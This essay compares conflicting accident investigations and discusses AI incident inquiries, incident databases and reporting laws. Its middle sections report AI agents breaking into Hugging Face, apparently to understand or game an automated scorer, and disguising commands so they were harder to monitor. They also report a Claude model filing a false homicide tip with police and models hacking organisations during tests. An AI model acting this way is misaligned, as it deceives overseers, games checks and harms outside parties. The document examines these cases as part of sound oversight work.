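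*The Chernobyl Accident: Updating of INSAG-1* (1992) gave much more weight to the reactor's design than the original INSAG-1 report had. The control rods had graphite sections at their lower ends. When operators tried to shut the reactor down with most of the rods withdrawn, the graphite displaced water at the bottom of the core and briefly increased the reaction there. An emergency shutdown could therefore cause the power surge it was supposed to prevent. Soviet specialists had seen this effect at another plant in 1983, but nobody had corrected the design or properly warned the operators at Chernobyl.

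The group also withdrew some of its accusations. It had criticised the operators for running the reactor at very low power, but no rule had forbidden this at the time. They had also switched off the emergency cooling system, but that had not affected the explosion. The group still thought the operators had acted unwisely, particularly by continuing the test after power had fallen far below the planned level.

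The new evidence came largely from two Soviet investigations completed in 1991. Both the old account and the new one came partly from people with something to protect. Valery Legasov, who headed the Soviet delegation in 1986, was deputy director of the institute that had led the scientific work of developing the reactor. Nikolai Shteynberg, who led one of the 1991 investigations, had worked at Chernobyl and became its chief engineer after the accident, so he might have wanted to defend its staff. But other specialists could check the effect of the control rods by calculation. The second account was better because it included this checkable fact, which the first had left out.

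### The 2016 Tesla crash: different legal questions

On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, when his Tesla Model S hit a truck turning across the highway. He was using Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. In January 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation without finding a defect. That September, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Autopilot's design had contributed to the crash.

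The reports agreed about how the car had behaved. Tesla had not designed its automatic braking to respond to a vehicle crossing the car's path, so neither the brakes nor Autopilot reacted to the truck. The regulator can order recalls for safety defects, so it examined whether these systems had one. It found no case in which the systems had failed to perform as designed, and estimated that the truck should have been visible to Brown for at least seven seconds.

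The NTSB cannot order a recall, but it investigates why a crash happened and how to prevent others. It named the truck driver's failure to give way and Brown's inattention as the probable cause, and added that Autopilot had allowed him to stop paying attention for long periods. During roughly 37 minutes of driving with Autopilot on, the car detected his hands on the wheel for about 25 seconds. The two findings do not contradict each other, because a system can work exactly as its maker intended and still contribute to a death.

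The legal questions do not fully explain the difference, though. The regulator accepted that a design can be defective if it fails to allow for predictable misuse. It considered this possibility in 2017 but was satisfied with the steps Tesla had taken.

The regulator's report also contained a statistic that seemed to show Autopilot saving lives. After cars received Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane, crashes serious enough to set off an airbag fell from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles, a drop of almost 40%. The regulator had compared crash rates before and after Autosteer was installed, whether or not drivers had switched it on. In 2018 it acknowledged that it had not assessed how effective Autosteer was.

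A small research company, Quality Control Systems, sued to obtain the data and published its analysis in 2019. Only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars had complete mileage records for both periods, and in those cars the crash rate had risen by 59%. For many of the others, the regulator had left out miles driven before the installation, which inflated the earlier crash rate. The analysis left no good reason to believe the 40% figure, but the 59% figure is not a reliable measure of Autosteer's effect either, because the 5,714 cars may have been unusual and the data did not show when drivers were using Autosteer.

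The regulator has moved much closer to the NTSB's view since its 2017 decision, which is no longer the current official American verdict on Autopilot. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention, although Tesla disagreed with the regulator's analysis. In April 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes, the regulator concluded that those checks had been too weak for such a permissive system. It found that predictable misuse had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. It then opened another investigation into whether the recall had fixed the problem, because some cars had crashed after receiving the recall update.

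### Five comparisons between reports

A reader with two conflicting reports can compare the question each body was asked, its access to evidence, its stake in the answer, its standard of proof and what it left untested. It helps to start with the question, because this can resolve the conflict. The reader can write out the full question each finding answers, such as "Should the government order a recall?" or "What would make another crash like this less likely?" If both answers can be true, the reader doesn't need to choose between them.

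It also helps to compare the evidence each body could see. Egypt's investigators interpreted some radar returns as unknown objects crossing the plane's path at about 1.4 times the speed of sound. They suggested that the first officer might have dived to avoid a collision, and complained that the United States would not release the radar data they needed to check this. If the United States did withhold the data, their complaint was legitimate. The NTSB's case would be more convincing if outsiders could examine those data. But missing data cannot show that an object was there, and Egypt called the radar evidence inconclusive.

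An official report may also leave out evidence that its investigators saw. The BEA objected that Ethiopia's extracts from the cockpit recording omitted passages that showed the first officer's difficulties. Someone who judged the crew only from those extracts would miss evidence that the BEA considered important.

A party's stake in a finding is a reason to check it, but does not prove it wrong. Collins had an interest in blaming a bird for the Ethiopian sensor's failure, because the alternative might have been a fault in its product or its wiring. Ethiopian Airlines' parent group operated the airport, including the programme for keeping birds off the runway, so an electrical fault would have been more convenient for Ethiopia. A reader who rejected every finding from an interested party would reject both explanations and learn nothing about the sensor.

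Readers learn more from evidence that the interested party could not easily have shaped, or from agreement by someone with different interests. The BEA's comments are valuable for this reason. France is home to Airbus, Boeing's main rival, so the BEA had no obvious national reason to shift blame from Boeing to the crew. Its support for the bird explanation is less valuable because the BEA relied on the same Collins tests.

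Investigators also differ in how much proof they require before naming a cause. The NTSB names a probable cause, while Egypt maintained that international rules call for "sufficient conclusive evidence" before investigators name one. A body with the stricter standard may decline to name a cause even if it finds the evidence just as persuasive. To compare the reports fairly, a reader can ask which explanation each body considered more likely than not.

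This comparison can also show that a body applied its standard unevenly. Egypt declined to name any cause as proven, but it called a mechanical defect "a plausible and likely cause" and declared that there was no evidence of a deliberate dive. The relief first officer's calm and the movements of the controls are evidence of a deliberate dive, even if they don't prove it. The American road regulator was more careful in 2017, when it noted that closing its investigation did not mean that no defect existed.

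The last step is to list what each body left untested. For Ethiopian 302 the list includes the electrical faults, and for the 2017 Tesla report it includes the effect of Autosteer when drivers were using it. A gap matters only if filling it could change the conclusion. Testing the wiring might have changed what investigators thought of the sensor, but not the finding that MCAS depended on it.

The same comparisons work for the accounts of the July break-in that OpenAI and its outside reviewers published in August 2026.

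| Comparison | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How did the agents get into Hugging Face, and what should the company change? | How did the agents behave, reason and work together? |
| Access | Its own staff, systems and records | Agents' records, mainly from the week beginning 7 July, under terms agreed with OpenAI |
| Stake | Its reputation, its legal exposure and its future products | Both organisations exist to study this kind of danger |
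| How firmly it stated the agents' aim | Called looking up solutions online a primary driver | Wrote that understanding the scorer "seemed" to be the primary motive |
| Left untested | Whether differently trained models would have attacked in the same set-up | Whether OpenAI's account of its staff's decisions is accurate |

The biggest gap concerns the decisions staff made in June and early July. To check OpenAI's account of them, an investigator would need the messages its staff exchanged between the alert of 27 June and the decision to resume testing on 7 July.

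## Setting up an inquiry that both sides can use

The terms of the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research covered only the agents' behaviour, not the messages among OpenAI's staff. An inquiry's terms determine much of what it can find. As with tests of a belief, it is easiest for both sides to agree on them in advance.

Whoever sets up an inquiry has to decide who appoints the investigators, what they may look into, what evidence they may see, who can remove material from their report, whether they assign blame, and how people who disagree can publish their objections. Aviation has had rules on all of this for decades. The international rules are in Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation. The United States adds the party system, in which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) brings the companies involved in an accident into the investigation.

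### How aviation makes these choices

Under Annex 13, the country where a plane crashes runs the investigation, through a body independent of its aviation regulator. An airline therefore can't choose its own investigators. Critics point out that the airline's government often can choose them, and that it may own the airline. The countries of the plane's registration, operator, designer and manufacturer may each send a representative. This partly remedies the problem, because foreign representatives see the same evidence and can contradict the country in charge.

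The NTSB has only about 400 employees, too few to know every aircraft in detail, so it asks airlines, manufacturers and unions to lend it experts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, is a party by law. The board excludes lawyers, insurers and anyone who represents people claiming damages, which also keeps out victims' families. The parties' experts help collect the facts. NTSB staff then do the analysis without them, although each party may submit its own proposed conclusions.

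Critics usually object that these experts work for companies that may be sued over the same crash. RAND, a research institute that reviewed the NTSB's methods around 2000, worried about this conflict of interest and urged the board to use more outside experts. Families also complain that the companies learn the facts long before they do. Defenders reply that nobody else knows the machines as well, and that the parties watch one another, since an airline will object if a manufacturer blames the pilots too readily. For an AI incident, that defence works only if a rival of the developer also takes part. Hugging Face could have filled that role in July, because it knew its own systems and had no reason to excuse OpenAI.

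Annex 13 lets investigators decide how far to look, based on what they expect to learn. This takes time, and they often miss the target of finishing within a year if possible. They make up for some of the delay by issuing a preliminary report after 30 days and urgent recommendations during the investigation.

The investigators must also have unhampered access to the wreckage and records, and the NTSB can issue subpoenas. A legal right of access does not prevent every dispute. Egypt, for example, complained about American radar data.

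Investigators don't publish everything they see. Annex 13 restricts the release of cockpit recordings, witness statements and medical records, because people may stop talking to investigators if they expect their words to be published. An official can still order the release of these records if the benefit outweighs the harm. American law treats trade secrets similarly. The NTSB normally has to keep them confidential, but it can publish them to protect health and safety, usually after hearing the company's objections.

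Parties to an investigation can't comment publicly on it while it is running. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash in California because the company had published its own account. Tesla said it had already chosen to leave, and accused the board of caring more about headlines than safety. Removal is a mild punishment for a company that would rather argue its case in public.

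Annex 13 makes prevention the only purpose of an investigation and rules out apportioning blame. This is supposed to make witnesses candid, but prosecutors in some countries seize the evidence anyway, and victims may feel that nobody has been held responsible for the harm. Investigators can also single someone out in a finding of probable cause without using the word "blame", as they did after the Tempe crash. Excluding blame is easier to defend if another body, with its own investigators, deals with liability.

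Annex 13 allows for dissent by giving other countries 60 days to comment on the draft report. It also has a rule on appending their comments, but a country faces no penalty for ignoring it, as Ethiopia did. At the NTSB, members vote in public and can publish a dissent, and the parties' submissions go into a public file.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI chose the people who would investigate it. Under an agreement of 29 July, METR sent two AI safety researchers, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, and a third, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, joined them. METR had recently described what such an investigation should ask, and six of the seven agreed questions were close to METR's own. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

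The scope excluded several of METR's other questions: how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry and its planned repairs. A security engineer who blamed the safeguards could not use the investigation to check that view, and neither could an AI safety researcher who blamed the training. The scope favoured neither side, but both had to rely on OpenAI's account of the cause they cared about most.

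OpenAI also set the period the inquiry covered, from 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using improvised message boards since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to an internal service that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came then. Confirming the 26 June claim was outside the inquiry's scope.

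The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had planned one two-day visit but made three visits.

| Visit | Agents' records available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more; the full message board arrived late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 | Much more about the agents' reasoning, but most of the attack seemed to be missing |
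| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in all | The sequence of events, and the fact that agents had disguised some commands |

Between the first two visits, METR offered OpenAI a choice. The company could supply a broader set of records, or the team could publish sooner and state what it had not seen. OpenAI chose earlier publication. The investigators then took a random sample of messages and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could do this for only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample, estimated that the records covered about 30% of the activity, and invited the team back. The final set of records covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board.

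Without that check, the team would have published a report based on less than a third of the attack, and neither the team nor its readers would have known how much was missing. The check took little effort, and any future inquiry could begin with it.

The investigators never had access to the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the model had done but not rerun it under other conditions.

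Many of the records ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), too much for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it did not say explicitly that an agent's conduct was plainly deceptive. The team did not catch it lying but was not confident that they would have noticed if it had. An aviation investigator who borrows a manufacturer's engineers has a similar problem, but can ask a rival's engineers to check their work.

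OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and the team had to paraphrase others. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the team made changes in response. At the top of the report, METR stated that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR had used much the same wording in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The statement is useful because it separates harmless deletions from damaging ones, but it applies only to evidence that the investigators saw.

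METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. The credits were used to analyse OpenAI's data, so they are a weaker reason for suspicion than METR's need for access to the next incident. METR acknowledged in a footnote that it knew its conduct might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. The team was right to disclose this influence, but readers can't tell which sentences would have been harsher without it.

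### Whether the access was worth the terms

In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, Jackson and Ford (2026) praised OpenAI for inviting outside investigators and called them some of the most respected people in their field. They objected that OpenAI, which had personal, institutional and financial incentives, had chosen the investigators and decided what they saw. They allowed that there might be legitimate reasons for the limits, but thought OpenAI should not have been the one to set them.

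The reply is that without voluntary access, much of this would have stayed hidden. Access let outsiders read the records of more than a thousand agents. Without it, they might still believe that the agents had broken in to steal answers. METR thought it very valuable to bring in independent researchers while OpenAI was still investigating. It called the exercise an excellent precedent and credited OpenAI's staff with answering questions and collecting data during a busy period. OpenAI also drew on the team's work for its own report, which might have been worse without it.

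The reply shows that the investigation was better than none, but Jackson and Ford were comparing it with one that OpenAI did not control. Voluntary access also creates a bias that readers can't detect from any single report, because companies are most likely to invite outsiders when they expect reasonably favorable findings.

An earlier case suggests that the choice of investigator matters more than the power to compel evidence. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel modelled partly on the NTSB, had no subpoena power. Microsoft cooperated with its review of a 2023 break-in by Chinese hackers, though it had not picked the board and had no right to edit the report. The board concluded that the intrusion had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

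### Conclusions without the evidence

Readers face a different difficulty when investigators have seen evidence that the public can't, as in METR's work on Anthropic. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

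Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or the training. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from its public report led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who had read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much. The review corrects this, but its readers have to take the reviewers' word for it.

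On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it would expand METR's access, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Six METR staff would get nearly the same access to Anthropic's internal tools as its own risk team, and Anthropic would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

Anthropic could still redact confidential information, and it did so heavily in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that much of the redacted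 evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second reader with different expectations would be most useful for evidence like this, but the redactions keep that reader from seeing it.

A month before the new access began, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) answered its title question with a flat no. It argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR's ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a client. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

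METR has nonetheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the company's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These disagreements are good evidence that METR does not approve whatever it reviews, but they do not answer the point about authority, since Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

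### A standing investigator for AI accidents

Cotra drew a similar conclusion from her own experience. According to Jackson and Ford, she wrote that nobody should have to rely on companies to bring in investigators or share data voluntarily. About a decade ago, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a permanent body, a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the NTSB. Such a board could appoint its own staff, demand records and decide for itself which trade secrets the public needed to know.

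The more prominent idea in Congress is a regulator. PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, announced in September, that would also create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI. An agency that wrote the rules would be badly placed to investigate accidents, because it might have to conclude that its own rules contributed to them. The NTSB began inside the Department of Transportation, and Congress made it fully independent in the 1970s for a similar reason.

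One drawback of the NTSB's independence is that it can recommend changes but can't order them. Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, reports that after a mid-air collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, the board made 33 recommendations to the FAA and judged its response to 11 of them unacceptable. For example, the FAA had not agreed to require a safety system called ADS-B In. An AI investigator would probably meet the same resistance, but the public would at least know what it had recommended and who had declined to follow the recommendations.

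Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, backs a different arrangement. In a September essay that SE Gyges quotes, he called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would also report incidents, and he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Evaluators already inside a company could start work on the first day, whereas METR's team arrived more than two weeks after the July attack. SE Gyges objects that bank supervisors have state power behind them, and suspects that the proposal could be a way to avoid real oversight.

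A government body has its own problems. Jackson and Ford want stronger oversight but concede that government control has many potential pitfalls, and that nobody agrees on what systematic outside monitoring should look like or how to enforce it. Critics who see AI regulation as a way for large companies to shut out small ones would presumably object to another agency, though their argument is weaker against an investigator that issues no licences. Expertise is a harder problem, because most people who understand the leading models work for the companies that make them. An AI board would have to borrow staff, as the NTSB does, but with fewer rivals to check their work. It would also need a threshold for opening a case, because agents misbehave far more often than airliners crash.

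The inquiry's legal basis also matters. The Cyber Safety Review Board rested on an executive order rather than its own law, and in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies.

Companies that invite investigators could offer better terms without waiting for Congress. The victim of an incident could nominate one member of the team. In July, that would probably have added a security engineer to the three AI safety researchers. The investigators could have the right to examine events outside the agreed dates if the evidence led there. Someone both sides trust could read the full report and rule on disputed redactions, and the company could append its objections instead of negotiating over tone. A company might refuse some of these terms, but OpenAI's agreement let METR describe the scope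 and terms of its work. A similar clause would let the next team tell readers which terms it had asked for but not received.

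## Deciding which incidents enter a database and what can be counted

Most AI incidents never get an inquiry, so people who want to learn from them look for patterns in public databases of hundreds or thousands of cases. Someone has to decide which events to include, and that decision affects whether AI seems to be getting safer or more dangerous.

### The three main collections

The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). Anyone can submit a report, and editors search for others. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires an incident to involve a specific event, an alleged harm or near harm, and an AI system without which the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way. One adequate public source is enough, and the editors do not independently verify every allegation.

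The OECD's monitor is largely automatic. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (where AI led to harm), hazards (where it plausibly could) and events that are neither.

The third collection is the MIT AI Incident Tracker. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it takes all its incidents from the AIID and uses language models to label them by cause, type of risk and severity. A trend in the tracker therefore doesn't independently confirm the same trend in the AIID.

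| Collection | Source of cases | Entry rule | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions and editors' searches, including many news articles | A specific event in which AI contributed to alleged harm or near harm | Numbered up to Incident 1618 at the end of July 2026 |
| OECD monitor | News articles, sorted by language models | An event in which AI led to harm or plausibly could | About 18,935 in November 2026 |
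| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database | None of its own | 1,600 |

The OECD's collection is almost 12 times as large as the AIID, but this doesn't mean it has found 12 times as much harm. In November, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years as a hazard, along with Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data centre parts. The AIID normally excludes forecasts.

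AIID editors add follow-up articles to the existing incident, while the OECD collects articles for four days after an event and warns that its system is likely to mistake later ones for separate events. The July break-in stayed in the news for months, so it could easily appear several times in the OECD's total.

The OECD's methodology page gives two figures for how many new incidents and hazards it records each day, about 10 and 30. The total rose from about 17,048 in mid-September to 18,935 around 10 November, or roughly 34 a day, so the higher figure is closer to the current pace.

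### How an entry rule shapes the lesson

Under the AIID's rule for near harm, an event qualifies if something outside the AI system prevented the harm, but usually not if the system's own safeguard worked as designed. For example, the database would include a case where a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, but normally not one where the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

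This rule is reasonable for a database of things that went wrong. But supporters and opponents of a technology often disagree about how much a working safeguard should reassure them, and the rule removes most of the supporters' evidence. A reader who browses the AI Incident Database to find out how often safeguards work will mainly see failures.

News coverage also affects which incidents enter a database. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language stories to be overrepresented, and harms inside private organisations to be underrepresented. For example, reporters may cover a chatbot that insults a celebrity but miss a benefits office that wrongly rejects applicants for years, because the rejections can look like ordinary administration.

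The politics of newspapers can affect which dangers seem most common. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos analysed English-language articles from six countries, published between 2022 and 2024, in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. In the United States, right-leaning outlets gave most prominence to malicious use of AI, while left-leaning outlets emphasised social, economic and environmental risks. Legislators would therefore get different priorities from a database built on only one group's coverage than from one built on the other's. The researchers could retrieve only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, so their sample favours free news sites.

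Editors' searches can correct some of this bias, but they also change the totals. Atherton, one of the AIID's editors, reports that the database added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, and 148 between May and July. In the later period, he noticed manipulated videos around Kosovo's election and worked backwards through the local press (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo. They account for more than a third of the increase, although several happened in 2025. A reader who saw only the figures might wrongly conclude that AI misuse in Kosovo had suddenly surged.

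A total also gives every entry the same weight. Under the AIID's rules, a single operation by hundreds of agents, like the July break-in, counts as one incident, while the crashes of two delivery robots into bus shelters in Chicago, two days apart, count as two.

Counting only serious incidents helps only if people agree on which ones are serious. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers separately rated the harms in ten AIID incidents. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Ten incidents are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is a reason to be wary of any chart of "severe" incidents.

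### The Philadelphia tip and what companies disclose

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model made by Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account. The company had set the model to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. It had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. The model found a tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description.

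Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after Claude submitted it, CBS News reported. The police had not known about it until then, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). They found it marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

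No database that relies on news could have included this case in September. The evidence was in the website's records, but a false tip from an AI system looks like any other spam. The public learned of the case only because Anthropic found and disclosed it. If another company's model did the same thing and the company never checked, its record would show no incident. Ranking companies by the number of incidents they disclose can therefore penalize those that search hardest. But the police complaint is fair too, and outsiders can't tell what else a company has found and kept private.

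The tip seems to meet the AI Incident Database's (AIID's) test for near harm, because the police website's spam handling was independent of Claude. The AIID dates incidents by when they happened, so the tip belongs in July even though editors could not have entered it before October. A chart of July's incidents drawn in September would have missed it. Recent months therefore tend to show fewer incidents than actually occurred. The AIID publishes a view of the gap between incidents and their first reports.

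Company searches can provide the number of cases examined, which news reports rarely do. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reported that Anthropic found three incidents among more than 141,000 test runs, or about one in 47,000. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search that found four cases of models reaching the open internet by mistake, or about one in 120 million transcripts.

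The lower rate doesn't show that Claude became 2,500 times safer, because the two sets of cases probably overlap and most of the additional transcripts may have given a model no opportunity to attack anything. The four cases also leave out the Philadelphia tip, because that model was supposed to be using live websites. Readers need to know what the company searched for, and where, to interpret a rate.

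### One count, two opposite claims

Suppose a database receives 200 reports of AI incidents in one year and 400 in the next. Over the same period, AI use triples from 100 million tasks to 300 million. Reports have doubled, but the rate has fallen by a third, from 2 per million tasks to 1.33.

When reported incidents double while the number of tasks triples, a campaigner can accurately say that reported incidents have doubled, and a company can accurately say that they have become a third less common per task. Neither figure suits every purpose. A police force that deals with AI fraud needs to know the total, while someone deciding whether to use an AI system cares more about the rate.

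Both claims also assume that people reported the same share of incidents in each year. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents in the first year and people reported 20% of them. The 400 reports in the second year could then mean that incidents doubled to 2,000 while the reporting rate stayed the same, or that there were still 1,000 incidents and people reported 40% of them.

| Share reported in the second year | Real incidents | Real incidents per million tasks | Change from 10 per million in the first year |
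|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,000 | 13.3 | Up by a third |
| 20% | 2,000 | 6.7 | Down by a third |
| 40% | 1,000 | 3.3 | Down by two thirds |

If detection improved enough for people to report 40% of incidents, reports would have doubled without any increase in harm. If detection got worse, perhaps because agents were working where nobody checked, the same 400 reports could reflect a fourfold increase in harm. The real rate would have risen if people reported less than about 13% of incidents in the second year.

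One way to estimate the share of incidents that goes unreported is to compare two collections. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. If one collection contains 200 incidents from a given year, another contains 150, and 30 appear in both, then the first found 20% of the second's cases. If its 200 cases are also about 20% of all incidents, the total is about 1,000. But this works only if the collections find their cases independently. The AIID and the OECD both depend heavily on news, so famous cases tend to appear in both and the estimate would be too low. The MIT tracker can't be used for this, because all its cases come from the AIID.

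The OECD's website notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. A worried reader can cite the apparent increase in attention, and a reassured reader can cite the falling share. The share is a poor measure of safety, though, because it would also fall if newspapers published more articles about AI companies' profits. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, compares 14 themes by their share of coverage. A theme's share can fall while its number of cases increases.

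Even the count for a single year can change. TechRound (2026) reported that the AIID had logged 346 incidents in 2025. Globaia, which charts AI incidents, gives 362 for the same year, citing Stanford University's AI Index. The likely reason is that the AIID keeps adding incidents to past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes. Comparisons between years are therefore reliable only within one copy of the database, and even then the latest year's count can be expected to grow.

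### What reporting laws will add

Laws that require developers to report incidents should uncover cases that journalists could not find. But as TIME noted, California's law and the EU's AI Act cover only the most serious incidents.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 | What the public will see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving models trained with more than 10^26 operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 | An anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 |
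| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents at large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Annual reports from a new state office |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants | 15 days, 10 for a death, or 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Largely waiting for the rules on high-risk systems, most of which EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone until December 2027 | The law doesn't require authorities to publish the reports |

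Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. Auditors might find incidents that a company missed or chose not to report. Australia may follow, since its prime minister announced in November that a new AI regulator would require rapid incident reporting.

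Even the July break-in might not count as a critical safety incident under California's SB 53, which lists four kinds. Two of them, stealing or tampering with a model's weights and losing control of a model, count only if they cause death or injury. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The break-in caused none of these harms.

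In the remaining kind of incident, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. OpenAI could point out that the agents mainly meant to deceive an automatic scorer. A critic could reply that disguising commands to the scorer also made the agents harder to monitor, and that OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. The Philadelphia tip would clearly fall below the threshold.

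The first Californian summary may therefore report very few incidents, or none. Some readers will take this as evidence that advanced AI is under control, and others that the threshold is too high. Anonymous totals can't settle the argument, because readers won't be able to tell whether the state's cases are new or already in the public databases. In 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* warned that future databases would face the same editorial challenges as the AIID. For example, an official will still have to decide whether to count one fault that affects 50 customers as one incident or 50.

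### Choices that make a database more useful to both sides

Editors should settle their entry rule before they collect cases and publish a dated version of it. The AI Incident Database instead describes its criteria as a "growing rule set". Its October guide made clear that a campaign and one event within it can each have an entry, which could raise the total even if incidents were no more frequent. The OECD changed its sorting method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older cases to match.

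A fixed rule may exclude kinds of incident that nobody anticipated. Editors who wrote a rule in 2022, for example, would probably not have thought of AI agents leaving messages for one another. When editors need to change a rule, they can apply the old and new versions to the same sample of cases and publish both counts, so that readers know how much of a rise in recorded incidents came from the change.

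Incident databases should also include near misses and mark them clearly. A database limited to actual harm would leave out the Philadelphia tip, although a more convincing tip might have wasted detectives' time. But near misses are more common than harmful incidents, and someone has to judge how close each came to causing harm. Journalists may also quote the combined total as if every case had hurt somebody, so the database should always show the two counts separately.

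A log of rejected cases would let readers check whether editors applied the rule evenly. It would show, for example, whether a database accepted most complaints about one company but rejected similar ones about its rival. Such a log is most needed for automatic systems. The OECD's models screen about 1,000 AI events a day and accept roughly 30. If they wrongly rejected 1% of the others, they would miss about ten cases a day, a third as many as they accept.

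Keeping a log of rejected incidents takes time, and publishing it could spread accusations that the editors thought unfounded. Listing only the type of event and the reason for rejection would avoid most of this harm. Editors could let outside reviewers see the full details of a random sample.

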